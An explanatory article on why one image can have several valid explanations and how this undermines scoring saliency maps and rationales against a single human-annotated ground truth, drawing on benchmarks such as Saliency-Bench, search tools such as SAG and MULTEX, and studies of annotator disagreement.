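# Multiple valid human explanations for one image and the problem of ground truth in explanation evaluation

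## What does it mean to score a model's explanation against a person's?

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture a label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "dog" or "sports car". Most current classifiers are neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers, which developers set by training the network on labelled pictures. Nobody writes down the rule by which such a network tells a cat from a dog, and inspecting the numbers does not reveal it. Researchers have therefore developed methods that produce an *explanation* for a single label, which can be an image region, a named feature or a sentence that gives the reason for the label. A common way to judge whether an explanation is good is to compare it with what a person marked or wrote for the same picture.

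The classifier returns a row of numbers, one for each possible label. Software usually rescales them to add up to one, and users read each as the model's confidence in that label. A *saliency map* is an attempt to show which parts of the picture mattered, which these numbers don't show. It is a grid of the same height and width as the picture, and it gives each part of the image a weight for its importance to the model's output. *Saliency-Bench* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a saliency method as a function that takes the image and the classifier and returns the map. Some methods calculate how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. Others cover random parts of the picture many times and record how the confidence changes. These are different notions of importance, and two methods can give conflicting maps for the same model and picture.

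A *rationale* is a reason given in words or as a named feature, such as "triangular ears" for "cat". It carries information that a map lacks, because a bright patch over a cat's ears could stand for their shape, their colour or the edge between fur and background.

### From a map to a score

Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, describe the usual scoring procedure. The evaluator treats a collection of object masks as the correct explanations, reduces each saliency map to a region, and uses a formula to compare each region with the corresponding mask. The human annotation in this comparison is the *reference explanation*.

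To reduce the map to a region, the evaluator sets a threshold and keeps every pixel whose weight exceeds it. There is no natural place to put the threshold. Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Interest*, set it at one standard deviation above the map's mean for one method, and for another kept the five image patches that contributed most to the prediction. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, used a multiple of the map's mean and tuned it separately for each method, with best values ranging from 0 to 5. The region used in the formula therefore depends partly on the evaluator's choices.

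Let S be the region from the map and G the reference region. Three scores are in common use, and each runs from 0 to 1:

- *Intersection over union* (IoU) is the area that S and G share, divided by the area they cover together: |S ∩ G| / |S ∪ G|.
- *Precision* is the share of S that lies inside G: |S ∩ G| / |S|.
- *Recall* is the share of G that S covers: |S ∩ G| / |G|.

For example, suppose a photograph of a cat is divided into 100 equal squares, and an annotator marks the head, which fills 20 of them. Thresholding the model's map leaves a region of 10 squares, 8 on the head and 2 on the neck. The two regions share 8 squares and together cover 20 + 10 − 8 = 22, so the IoU is 8/22, or about 0.36. Precision is 8/10 = 0.8 and recall is 8/20 = 0.4. If the annotator instead outlines the whole cat, which fills 50 squares including the neck, and the model and its map stay the same, precision rises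 to 1, while recall and IoU both fall to 10/50 = 0.2.

As the second half of the example shows, when a small region lies wholly inside a large reference, its IoU equals the ratio of the two areas, however well chosen the region is. Boggust and colleagues therefore read the scores together. They take high precision with low recall to suggest that the model relied on part of the object, such as a dog's face. In a user study by Zhao and colleagues, participants accepted maps that spilled over the edge of an object more readily than maps that covered too little of it.

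The *pointing game* needs no threshold. Zhang and colleagues introduced it in 2016 to test whether a map can single out one object in a crowded scene. The evaluator finds the highest-weighted point of the map and counts a hit if that point falls inside the reference and a miss otherwise. Accuracy is the proportion of hits. The map doesn't have to cover the whole object, so the cat map above would pass against both references as long as its peak lay on the head.

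Pointing-game scores need a baseline. On VOC07, a test set of 4,952 photographs with boxes around the objects, always pointing at the centre of the picture scored 69.5%, while the best method in the paper scored 85.1%. On the more crowded COCO photographs, the scores were 27.7% and 53.8%. A method's ranking can also change with the task. The paper's best method in the pointing game did badly at drawing a box around the main object, where success required an IoU of at least 0.5. It failed on 57.0% of images, compared with 38.7% for a plainer variant of the same method. The paper attributes this to the method highlighting only the most distinctive part of an object, which is enough to score a hit but not to box the whole object.

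### Three things that go by the name of ground truth

All these formulas take the reference as given. The literature generally calls it *ground truth*, whether it is an outline of the object, a person's account of why the label fits, or a cause that a researcher has planted in synthetic data.

An outline shows where an object is. Outlines and boxes are plentiful because other branches of computer vision need them, and evaluators reuse them. Boggust and colleagues, for instance, treat the boxes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, as the features important to a human decision. A box around a dog encloses the whole animal, including the parts that would not help anyone tell it from a wolf, and leaves out everything around it.

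An account of why the label fits, unlike an outline of the object, records what a person would point to as the reason. Researchers collect these accounts by asking annotators to justify their label in words or highlight the features they consider relevant. The answers can differ greatly from the outline. In the 2016 study by Zhang and colleagues, one classifier trained to tag stock photographs produced a map for the tag "father" that fell mostly on the child. That map would count as a miss if scored against an outline of the man, but a person asked why the picture shows a father might well point at the child too.

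Researchers can establish what a successful model must have used by planting the cause themselves. They either build the pictures so that a known feature determines the label, for example by composing them from simple shapes, or insert a small pattern that makes the model change its answer. A milder version uses real photographs. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, arranged four photographs in a two-by-two grid, two from the target class and two from other classes, and expected the positive weight in the explanation map to fall on the two target photographs. They note that this is an approximation, since nobody knows the correct weight of each pixel.

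The difference is clearest when a model has learned something odd. Boggust and colleagues mention the possibility of a classifier that uses snow to predict "arctic fox". Suppose a map for such a classifier correctly marks the snow and nothing else. Its IoU is 0 against both an outline of the animal and a person's marks on the ears and white coat. The same map would get a perfect score in a synthetic dataset where the researcher had made snow the only clue to the label.

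### Plausibility and faithfulness

Two properties of an explanation account for these different results. *Plausibility* is how far an explanation agrees with the reasons people find convincing. *Faithfulness* is how accurately it describes what the model's output depended on. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) includes both among seven properties that an explanation should have, with faithfulness under the name fidelity. It reviews 362 publications that proposed automatic measures of explanation quality and sorts the measures into 41 groups. The largest group, with 119 publications, consists of comparisons with a ground-truth dataset. The next largest, with 75, consists of tests that alter the parts of the input an explanation ranks as important and observe how the prediction changes.

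The review lists comparison with ground truth under both plausibility and fidelity because, according to its online companion from DFKI, the German research centre where the reviewers work, the property being tested depends on where the reference came from. Agreement with the reference bears on fidelity if the way the data were produced leaves only one possible reason for the label, and on plausibility if the reference comes from human judgement or from existing outlines used in its place. Two studies can therefore report the same IoU against "ground truth" but measure different properties.

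A saliency map depends on both the classifier and the explanation method, and either can be at fault, so a map that looks right does not show that the model works properly. A map that highlights areas outside the object may correctly show that the model used the background, or it may misrepresent a model that used the object. A map that highlights the object may also misrepresent a model that used the background. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that people who look at an unexpected map cannot tell with confidence whether the classifier or the explanation method has failed. An overlap score has the same problem, because its formula includes only the map and the reference, not the model.

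Faithfulness tests measure whether an explanation matches the model's behavior. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) hides patches of the image step by step, in order of their weight in the explanation map, and tracks the change in the model's confidence. It scores overlap with annotated parts separately. The two kinds of test can disagree. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, cautions that a heatmap may suggest that the model attends to a lesion even when altering the highlighted region has little effect on the prediction. It also shows that the ranking of explanation methods may depend on how the evaluator chooses to alter the image.

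Researchers disagree about whether faithfulness or plausibility should come first. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a position paper on language models, argues that evaluations often conflate the two, and that a test of faithfulness should ignore how convincing an explanation is. *There is More to Attention* (2025) compares maps with records of where people looked in the picture, which it treats as ground truth. It argues that plausibility should take precedence because people will read the maps. This is a reasonable position on what makes a map readable, but matching those records is weak evidence about the model, since a program that drew human-looking maps without consulting the classifier would score very well.

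### One picture, one annotation

Saliency-Bench is a good example of how benchmarks put these ideas into practice. It gathers eight datasets for image classification, converts them to a common format, and pairs each picture that has an explanation with one ground-truth annotation. The origin of the annotation varies a good deal:

| Dataset | What the label states | Images | What serves as the reference |
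|---|---|---|---|
| Gender-XAI | man or woman | 5,000 | regions that annotators considered relevant to the label |
| Environment-XAI | natural or urban scene | 5,000 | regions that annotators considered relevant to the label |
| Disease-XAI | lung nodule or none | 5,250 | consensus of radiologists' markings |
| Cancer-XAI | pancreatic tumour or none | 361 | tumour outline |
| Security-XAI | prohibited item or none | 17,654 | box around the item |
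| Pet-XAI | breed of cat or dog | 7,390 | outline of the animal |
| Action-XAI | one of 127 activities | 11,511 | visual explanation from an earlier dataset |
| Object-XAI | one of 20 kinds of object | 4,318 | outline of the object |

Only the first two rows come from people the benchmark's makers asked to mark the evidence for a label. For Pet-XAI and Object-XAI, Zhang and colleagues call the outlines "proxies" for human explanations, assuming that someone who had to justify the label would mark the animal or the object. That assumption may be fair for telling a dog from a cat, but it is less clearly so for the 37 breeds in Pet-XAI, since the reasons for choosing one breed over another presumably concern particular parts of the animal.

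The benchmark reports mean IoU and the pointing game as measures of *alignment*, which corresponds to plausibility when the reference comes from people. It measures faithfulness with an insertion test, in which the evaluator starts from a blank image, adds the pixels that the map ranks highest, and records how quickly the model's confidence in the label rises. These measures can give very different results. On the Gender-XAI dataset with the ResNet-18 network, Integrated Gradients had the highest mean IoU of the six methods (0.344) but the lowest scores on the pointing game (0.214) and the insertion test (0.363). Another method, RISE, had almost the same IoU (0.342) and an insertion score of 0.845. These figures come from only one dataset and one network. Over all datasets, the correlation between IoU and the insertion score was positive for every method but ranged from 0.24 to 0.83, so a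 high IoU does not reliably predict a high insertion score.

How the annotations were made matters as much as the formulas. For Gender-XAI and Environment-XAI, five annotators were asked to highlight key areas that they believed contributed to the classification. Several evaluators then reviewed the marked regions to ensure quality and remove individual bias. Such a review can catch careless or eccentric marks, but its description mentions no step for checking whether a different region would have justified the label equally well. The consensus rule in Disease-XAI keeps what at least half of the radiologists agreed on. This suits the question of whether a nodule is present, but it discards minority markings without establishing why they differed. An outline of an animal can be complete without showing which of the animal's features are reasons for the label.

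Researchers who work with text met this problem early. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark in which rationales are passages that support an answer, notes that a rationale should be sufficient for the answer but need not contain all the evidence for it. For some of its datasets, it therefore adds a set of test annotations that mark all the supporting evidence. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) tested human rationales with a range of language classifiers and found that even sufficiency was uncertain, because the marked passages did not necessarily let a model reach the prediction it made from the full text.

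Scoring against a single annotation nevertheless treats it as a *gold standard*, a reference so correct and complete that any departure from it counts as an error. The procedures described above do not show that the annotation is complete, and one label can have several sufficient reasons. DFKI itself notes that models may find valid rationales that people did not supply. Suppose that, in the photograph of the cat, the annotator marked the head but the model's map fell on the striped tail. The map would score an IoU of 0 and a miss in the pointing game, and so would a map that fell on the sofa behind the cat. Many people would accept the tail as a reason for "cat" and few would accept the sofa, but an evaluator with only one annotation cannot tell the two cases apart.

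## Why can one classification have several sufficient reasons?

Most objects have more than one recognizable part. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "robin" and gives the same label with nearly the same confidence when it receives only the bird's head or only its wing. Either part is then sufficient for the label, and an explanation that names only one of them is correct but incomplete.

Some parts of an image are sufficient only in combination. In the following invented example, the classifier gives the whole photograph a confidence of 0.90, and the evaluator accepts a region as sufficient if it keeps at least 90% of that confidence, or 0.81.

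| Parts left visible | Confidence in "robin" | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| head, wing and tail | 0.90 | yes |
| head and wing | 0.88 | yes |
| head and tail | 0.86 | yes |
| wing and tail | 0.83 | yes |
| head | 0.85 | yes |
| wing | 0.60 | no |
| tail | 0.30 | no |

The full account is now "the head, or the wing together with the tail". In logical notation this is head ∨ (wing ∧ tail), a disjunction (terms joined by "or") of conjunctions (terms joined by "and"). Each conjunction is a *minimal sufficient explanation*, a part of the image that is enough for the classifier to keep its label but is no longer enough if any piece is removed.

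To define this formally, let x be the image, c the label and f_c(x) the classifier's confidence in that label. For any set N of image patches, let f_c(N) be the confidence when only N is visible and the evaluator has masked everything else, for instance by painting it black. With a threshold P, here 0.9, N is a minimal sufficient explanation if

- f_c(N) ≥ P · f_c(x), and
- f_c(M) < P · f_c(x) for every smaller set M inside N.

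A sufficient reason is minimal if removing any part would make it insufficient, so a minimal reason need not be the smallest one. The wing and tail together are minimal because neither is sufficient alone, even though the head is a smaller explanation. The head and wing together are sufficient but not minimal, since the head is sufficient without the wing.

Redundancy also makes the results misleading for any method that hides one part at a time. In the example, hiding the head lowers the confidence by only 0.07, hiding the wing by 0.04 and hiding the tail by 0.02, so a map built this way would give every part a low weight. But hiding the head and wing together, which leaves only the tail, lowers the confidence to 0.30. To stop the classifier from assigning the label, the evaluator has to hide something from every minimal sufficient explanation, which here means the head plus either the wing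 or the tail.

Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* that whether a sufficient explanation exists depends on both the classifier and the parts of the input that the explainer may select. For example, if an evaluator allowed only single patches, an image that needed two patches to justify its classification would have no sufficient explanation.

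### Searching for sufficient regions

Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, searched for minimal sufficient explanations in the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet, using VGGNet, an image classifier from 2014. They divided each photograph into a 7 by 7 grid of patches, blacked out all but a few, and accepted the visible region as sufficient if VGGNet kept at least 90% of its original confidence.

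A grid of 49 patches has 2^49 subsets, about 563 trillion, which is too many to test. Shitole and colleagues used *beam search*, which follows a limited number of promising candidates. The search starts from the patches with the highest weights in an existing saliency map. At each step it extends every candidate by one patch, trying the 15 highest-weighted patches that the candidate lacks. It then runs the classifier on the results, keeps the best-scoring ones and continues until they reach the 90% mark. The widest search followed 15 candidates at a time.

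About 80% of the photographs had a sufficient region of ten patches or fewer, roughly a fifth of the picture. Regions of the same size from two saliency methods, Grad-CAM and I-GOS, were sufficient for only about 50%. VGGNet can therefore label most of these photographs from a small area, so the rest of the picture could have a second sufficient region.

How often an image has a second sufficient reason is less clear. Many of the regions were near-duplicates, so Shitole and colleagues counted two as different only if they shared no patches or, in a looser count, at most one. With the widest search, they report a mean of 1.87 explanations per image under the stricter count and 4.51 under the looser one. They also report only one explanation for 79% of images under the stricter count and 59% under the looser one.

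These two sets of figures are hard to reconcile. The paper gives the most common number of explanations as 2 without overlap and 3 with one shared patch, but if 79% and 59% of images, respectively, have exactly one, the most common number must be 1 in both cases. The means don't fit either. Without overlap, 79% of images are listed with one explanation, 15% with two, 2% with three and 1% with four. The remaining 3% would need more than 20 explanations each for the mean to reach 1.87, but a search that follows 15 candidates returns at most 15.

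In the abstract of the version in *Advances in Neural Information Processing Systems*, *One Explanation is Not Enough* claims only that "many images" have multiple localized explanations, without giving a number. The percentages support that weaker claim. About a fifth of the photographs had at least two completely separate explanations, and about two-fifths had at least two if they could share a patch. The averages of "2" and "5" explanations per image in the paper's conclusion need to be corrected or reconciled with the percentages before anyone relies on them. The search probably also missed some explanations, since widening it from 3 candidates to 15 lowered the share of images with only one from 84% to 79%.

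Shitole and colleagues designed the *structured attention graph* (SAG) to present several explanations at once. It starts from up to three minimal sufficient explanations that overlap as little as possible. Below each one, the graph shows what remains after removing a single patch and the new confidence, and it continues downwards until the confidence falls below 40%. A reader can therefore see the alternatives and how much each patch contributes within them.

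One of their graphs explains an error in which VGGNet labelled a picture of a seashore "shopping cart", apparently because a fence on the coast looked like one. The fence alone gave a confidence of 52%, and the fence with its reflection gave more than 83%, but the reflection was not sufficient on its own.

In a user study, 60 engineering students saw two partly hidden versions of a photograph and chose the one they thought the classifier would label with higher confidence. Those who had a SAG got 8.6 out of 10 questions right on average, compared with 5.4 for I-GOS, 5.3 for Grad-CAM and 5 expected from guessing. The task suits a SAG unusually well, because the graph lists confidences for partly hidden versions of the same photograph. With another 40 participants, scores were significantly lower when the graph showed only the sufficient regions and left out the steps below them. Having several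 explanations helped, but so did seeing how confidence fell as more of each region was hidden.

### A stricter test

Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, object that the SAG method admits too many explanations. SAG accepts a region if the classifier keeps enough confidence in the original label, even if another label now ranks higher. In their tool, MULTEX, an explanation is a minimal set of pixels for which the classifier still ranks the original label first when every other pixel is set to a fixed masking colour.

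The objection has less force at the 90% threshold than at lower ones. Confidences add up to one, so no other label can overtake a label with more than 0.5. If the full picture scored above about 0.56, a region that keeps 90% of that confidence must also keep the top label, so the objection applies only to less certain classifications. Chockler and colleagues found that, at the 90% threshold, 94% of SAG's explanations on a set of ImageNet photographs were for the top label, compared with 84% and 86% on two other datasets. At a 1% threshold, which Shitole and colleagues did not use, the share on ImageNet fell to 2%, and Chockler and colleagues reasonably call the results uninformative.

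The top-label rule can also be lenient because, with many labels to choose from, the winner may have a low score. In one photograph that the network ResNet50 labels "tennis racket", MULTEX found three sufficient regions. Two overlap with the racket and have a confidence of about 0.23. The third is part of the player's shorts, with a confidence of 0.25. A tool that returned only one of the racket regions would not have shown the user that the shorts could produce the same label.

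Chockler and colleagues also ask how many explanations an image could have in principle. No minimal explanation can contain another, so Sperner's theorem, a result in combinatorics, limits the number of explanations for n pixels to C(n, ⌊n/2⌋), the number of ways to choose half of them (rounded down). An entirely green image reaches this limit if the classifier checks whether at least half of the pixels are green. Any half of the pixels is then a minimal sufficient explanation, which gives 6 explanations for 4 pixels and about 63 trillion for 49. This is a worst case for an artificial classifier, but it rules out any general method guaranteed to list every explanation.

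Knowing one explanation doesn't generally make it easier to find another. Deciding whether a candidate is an explanation is DP-complete, and Chockler and colleagues prove that this remains true even when a different explanation is already known. DP-complete problems are the hardest in DP, a class of problems that each combine a question from the class NP with one from its counterpart co-NP. Choosing a given number of explanations that don't overlap too much is also hard (NP-hard), and practical tools have to approximate.

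MULTEX first ranks the pixels by *responsibility*, a measure from the theory of causation. If the smallest cause that includes a pixel has k members, the pixel's responsibility is 1/k. In the robin example, if falling below 0.81 counts as losing the label, no single part is a cause, because hiding it alone does not lose the label. The head and wing together are a cause, as are the head and tail, so each part has a responsibility of 1/2. This avoids treating redundant parts as unimportant. Exact values are intractable to compute, so MULTEX estimates them by masking random blocks of the picture and subdividing the important ones.

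The tool then places circular "searchlights" at random positions and shows the classifier only the pixels inside them. It enlarges each searchlight, or moves it towards pixels of higher responsibility, until the classifier gives the visible part the original label. Finally, it removes pixels that aren't needed for that label and discards explanations that overlap by more than a chosen limit.

Chockler and colleagues compared MULTEX with SAG on ResNet50 and allowed no overlap between explanations. Both tools found at least one explanation for every image. The table gives the share of images with more than one explanation, calculated from the study's counts. In the last column, MULTEX required the top label but set no minimum confidence.

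| Dataset | Images | SAG, 90% threshold | MULTEX, 90% threshold | MULTEX, no minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (reduced validation set) | 3,923 | 30% | 48% | 92% |
| VOC2012 | 1,449 | 21% | 36% | 80% |
| ECSSD | 1,000 | 27% | 45% | 84% |

MULTEX found several explanations more often than SAG, even though its criterion was stricter. One likely reason is that its explanations were smaller, covering about 8% of the picture on average compared with 14% for SAG, so more of them fit in one picture. However, SAG found five or more explanations for 84 of the ImageNet photographs, compared with 31 for MULTEX at the same threshold. Neither search is exhaustive, so each can miss regions that the other finds.

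The number of explanations also varies with the network. Chockler and colleagues found fewer for a vision transformer than for ResNet50, a convolutional network. *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (2022) distinguishes "compositional" networks from "disjunctive" ones. A compositional network bases its decision on many image patches jointly, and the conference version (2024) adds that losing some of them may lower its confidence without changing the decision. A disjunctive network has several separate routes to the same label. The study links part of the difference to batch normalization, a common way of rescaling signals in convolutional networks, which made networks less compositional. Training a transformer to imitate a convolutional network made it more disjunctive. Two networks can therefore give the same image the same label, one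 with a single sufficient reason and the other with several.

### Reasons made of concepts

Finding a region that suffices for the label does not show which of its features matter, such as shape, colour or texture. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, therefore search for minimal sets of named concepts instead of patches. They use CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to help locate concepts such as "harbour" or "forest" in a classifier's internal representation. They then erase concepts from the representation and check whether the prediction changes. A concept-based *abductive explanation* is a minimal set of concepts that keeps the prediction the same when all the others are erased.

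With vocabularies of 150 to 300 concepts, a single image can have hundreds or thousands of explanations, though the count depends heavily on the method, as it does with image regions. For photographs that a ResNet18 network correctly labelled "car", one search algorithm found an average of 42.5 abductive explanations per image. A second algorithm, which also tested each image with explanations found for the others, found an average of 547.7. With a different way of erasing concepts, the same two algorithms found averages of 31.6 and 91.6.

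Most of these explanations apply to few images, but a small number are widely shared. In the cases that Canizales and colleagues examined in detail, such as correctly labelled cars or cats, ten or fewer explanations were usually enough to cover every image in the group. Explanations with one or two concepts tended to cover more images than longer ones.

The shared reasons are not always sensible. Canizales and colleagues asked a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to judge which concepts were relevant to each label. The explanations leaned towards relevant concepts, but a considerable share mixed relevant and irrelevant ones. The combination of boat, sausage, wreck and sea was among the most widely shared explanations for "ship", and for satellite images of annual crops, "fairy" and "coal" each formed an explanation by itself. Both examples come from CLIP used directly as a classifier. They do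 not establish that CLIP associates sausages with ships, because erasing some concepts may also alter the strength of those that remain. For the ResNet and VGG networks, the concepts also have to be translated approximately from CLIP's representation, and Canizales and colleagues suggest that the quality of this translation may explain some of the differences in plausibility between networks. The judgements of relevance also came from a model rather than a group of people.

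### How much the method shapes the result

All these tests modify the input and take the classifier's response as evidence about the original image. With an average MULTEX explanation, about 92% of the picture is a uniform colour, which makes it very different from the photographs the network was trained on. The edge of a black area may also resemble part of an object. When Shitole and colleagues blurred the hidden patches instead of blacking them out, a region of a given size was sufficient for more images. They suspect that false edges around the black patches had lowered the classifier's confidence.

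Chockler and colleagues defend masking by pointing out that objects in ordinary photographs often block one another. Covering a cat's ear does not alter the pixels of its eye, so they treat the result as a valid image. This shows that masking one part leaves the others unchanged, but not that a classifier responds to a lone ear on a flat background as it does to the same ear on a cat. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) proposes the stricter condition that a region be sufficient under several kinds of masking. A region that is sufficient only because of an accidental edge created by the masking would be less likely to meet this condition.

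Even then, "sufficient" would mean sufficient against a few chosen backgrounds. Canizales and colleagues start from the much stronger definition in formal logic, which requires the chosen features to guarantee the label whatever values the other features take. A cat's head would rarely meet this definition, since the rest of the frame could contain a large dog. To avoid checking every combination, Canizales and colleagues assume *monotonicity*, meaning that restoring an erased concept never turns the prediction away from the original label. Shitole and colleagues make a similar assumption about patches when they write the explanations as a logical formula. The assumption can fail for pictures because revealing more of an image may reveal evidence for another label, such as the dog.

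The threshold greatly affects the count. On the ImageNet photographs in the table above, dropping MULTEX's 90% requirement while keeping the same network and search raised the share of images with several explanations from 48% to 92%. Patch size also matters. Each patch in a 7 by 7 grid covers about 2% of the picture, so a bird's eye and beak may fall into the same patch, where the search cannot separate them. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) uses the same 90% criterion but divides the image into superpixels, which are irregular patches of similar pixels, and also finds several minimal sufficient explanations for a single image.

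A statement such as "this photograph has three explanations" is therefore incomplete without the network, the masking, the threshold, the size of the pieces and the permitted overlap. The evidence that images have more than one explanation is much stronger than the evidence for any particular number. In the results above, the share of images with at least two separate regions ranges from about a fifth to nine-tenths. Even at the lowest figure, an evaluator should not assume that a single region is the complete answer.

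These regions are not always reasons a person would accept. The tennis player's shorts are sufficient for ResNet50, but nobody would accept them as a reason for "tennis racket". A person may also give a good reason that is not enough on its own for a particular network. The experiments show that the classifier could have reached its label from any of several regions. It is reasonable to expect people to have several reasons too, since a human observer can recognize a peacock by its neck or its tail, but the experiments do not measure which reasons people give or how often those reasons differ.

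### Different questions about the same label

The alternative explanations so far all answer the same question, why the picture gets its label, but people can also have different questions in mind. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) classifies these questions by *reference frame* and *granularity*. The reference frame is what the explanation compares the label with. "Why a husky?" names no alternative, while "why a husky and not a shih-tzu?" asks only for what separates the two breeds. Granularity is how broad the category is, so "why a dog?" is a coarser question about the same photograph.

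The three questions have different answers. General dog features explain why the animal is a dog but do not distinguish a husky from a shih-tzu, because both breeds have them. Fur texture may distinguish the two breeds, but Elisha and colleagues note that it could be irrelevant to why the picture shows a dog rather than a cat. In the "head or wing" case, each part is a correct answer to the same question, whereas here a correct answer to one question can be a wrong answer to another.

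Elisha and colleagues adapted existing saliency methods to produce a separate map for each kind of question. For a photograph of a sports car, they show one map for "why a sports car?", another for "why a sports car and not a convertible?" and a third for "why a sports car and not other cars?". To test the maps, they hide the most highly weighted pixels in steps of 10%. When comparing two labels, they track the gap in confidence between them. For a broad category such as "car", they average the change in confidence over its members, which include sports cars, cabs and limousines.

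Across ten saliency methods and four networks, scores were generally higher for questions about a broad category than for questions that distinguish one class from its close relatives. Elisha and colleagues infer that broad categories are easier to explain. This is plausible, since related classes share many features, but the gap in scores is weak evidence by itself because the formulas average different quantities. The tests also measure only faithfulness, so they don't show which questions users most often have in mind.

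Whether a region is sufficient also depends on the list of available labels, even when nobody names an alternative. Because confidences add up to one, a region can raise the score for "husky" only by lowering the scores of other labels. If the list contains just "dog", "cat" and "car", a muzzle may be sufficient for the classifier to choose "dog". If it contains dozens of breeds, the same muzzle in the same image may be insufficient because it leaves the classifier undecided between several of them.

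Human annotations can have the same ambiguity. For example, the instruction to annotators in Saliency-Bench doesn't give an alternative label to compare against. If two people received such an instruction for an image of a husky, one might mark the muzzle and ears because they show a dog, and the other might mark the blue eyes because few other breeds have them. Their marks might not overlap at all, but each person might agree with the other's answer once they knew which question the other was answering.

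## How much do people's explanations of the same image differ?

The example of two people marking a husky's muzzle and its blue eyes was hypothetical. Comparing real people's marks is not enough to find out how often they differ in this way, because differences between marks can have several causes. Two people may disagree about the label, with one choosing "husky" and the other "wolf". They may agree on the label but have different reasons for it, which researchers call *within-label variation*. Or they may have the same reason but outline it differently, for instance when both mean the muzzle but one draws a wider circle.

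Differences between people's explanations show that a label has several acceptable explanations only when people give different reasons for the same label. A reason for "wolf" is not an alternative reason for "husky", and two people who outline the muzzle differently are still giving the same reason.

Overlap scores do not distinguish annotators who had different reasons from annotators who marked the same reason differently. Suppose the photograph of a cat is divided into 100 squares, and one annotator marks the head (20 squares) while another marks only 4 of those squares, on the ears. Their IoU is 4/20 = 0.2. The second annotator may think the ears make the animal a cat, or may have meant the head and marked it hastily. Even identical outlines can stand for different reasons, as can a bright patch on a saliency map. The best evidence about reasons therefore comes from studies in which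 people wrote them down, and most of those studies asked about text rather than images.

### Five people and one photograph

Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, collected people's written reasons for their judgments about photographs. They used *visual entailment*, a task in which a person decides whether a photograph makes a statement definitely true ("entailment"), makes it definitely false ("contradiction") or leaves it open ("neutral"). In the text version, *natural language inference*, a written passage replaces the photograph. Their dataset, VariNLI-VE, pairs each of 225 statements with a photograph and with a caption of that photograph. The same five people judged both versions of an item, always the caption first. For each judgment, they gave a label, a one-sentence explanation and a confidence rating from 1 to 6, for a total of 2,250 annotations.

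Disagreement about the label was common. All five people chose the same label for 92 of the 225 photographs (41%), and one person dissented on another 68. The annotators remained fairly confident even when they disagreed, with a mean rating of 4.76 for photographs that split them three to two, compared with 5.41 for unanimous ones. Disagreement rose for 85 items and fell for 63 when people saw the photograph instead of the caption. Disagreement was probably higher than it would be for ordinary image classification, because Riedler and colleagues chose statements that earlier annotators had labelled neutral, and because it is harder to tell whether a dog is happy than whether a picture shows a dog.

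The researchers took the 170 items on which the amount or pattern of disagreement had changed between caption and photograph. For each item, they compared each annotator's explanation for the caption with the same annotator's explanation for the photograph, which made 850 pairs across the five annotators. One researcher classified all the pairs by hand, and a second independently classified 101 of them and agreed with the first on 89.1%.

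| From caption to photograph | Explanation pairs |
|---|---|
| label and reason both changed | 414 |
| label and reason both stayed the same | 234 |
| label stayed the same, reason changed | 157 |
| label changed, reason stayed the same | 14 |

The other 31 pairs were presumably too brief or generic to classify. Of the 391 pairs with an unchanged label and a clear enough reason, 157 (40%) had a different reason.

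This figure compares one person's reasons for a text and for an image, not two people's reasons for the same image. It is unsurprising that reasons change when the evidence does. For example, one annotator rejected a statement about a girl after reading the caption and again after seeing the photograph. The first reason was that the girl was playing rather than learning a new program, and the second was that her parents were not there.

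The paper gives examples of how two people's explanations of the same photograph can differ, but no count. One item asks whether "a hunter is posing with his dog". One annotator accepted the statement because the man was hunting, two rejected it because he was shooting rather than posing, and two left it open. Riedler and colleagues suggest that people may "zoom in" on one aspect of a picture that is open to many readings. In this case, the different focus led to different labels. Responses to the same item's caption varied within a single label. All five people chose "neutral", but their explanations raised different doubts, such as whether the man was a hunter, whether he was posing and whether the dog was his.

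Existing data could be used to count how often people give different reasons for the same label. The five annotators form ten pairs per photograph, or 2,250 pairs in total, and the published label counts imply that 1,561 of these pairs agreed on the label. Both annotators in each agreeing pair wrote a reason, and someone could compare the two reasons in the way that Riedler and colleagues compared captions with photographs.

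### Different reasons for the same text

Researchers in natural language inference have studied within-label variation for longer. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanations* (Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe, 2023) introduced LiveNLI, a dataset of 122 items with at least ten annotators each. The annotators chose one or more labels, explained their choice and highlighted the words that mattered most to it.

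Jiang and colleagues found within-label variation in 16 of the 122 items (13%). In one, a speaker in the passage complains about being sick of winter and how dead everything looks, and the statement is "I'm so sick of summer". Two annotators chose "contradiction", but for different reasons. One took the two sentences to be about the same season, so "summer" was wrong. The other reasoned that someone who hates dead winter foliage probably loves summer. In 28 items, annotators appeared to be answering different questions about the same statement, as in the husky example. They usually chose different labels when this happened, but sometimes chose the same one.

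Annotators agreed poorly on which words to highlight, even when they chose the same label. Jiang and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Alpha averaged 0.22 across all annotators and between 0.25 and 0.31 among those who had chosen the same label. Much of this disagreement could come from how much text people highlighted rather than from their reasons. The interface let people drag across whole clauses, and on average their explanations mentioned only 57% of the words they had highlighted. Conversely, three people highlighted only the words "simile" and "metaphor" but chose three different labels because they disagreed about how similes and metaphors are related.

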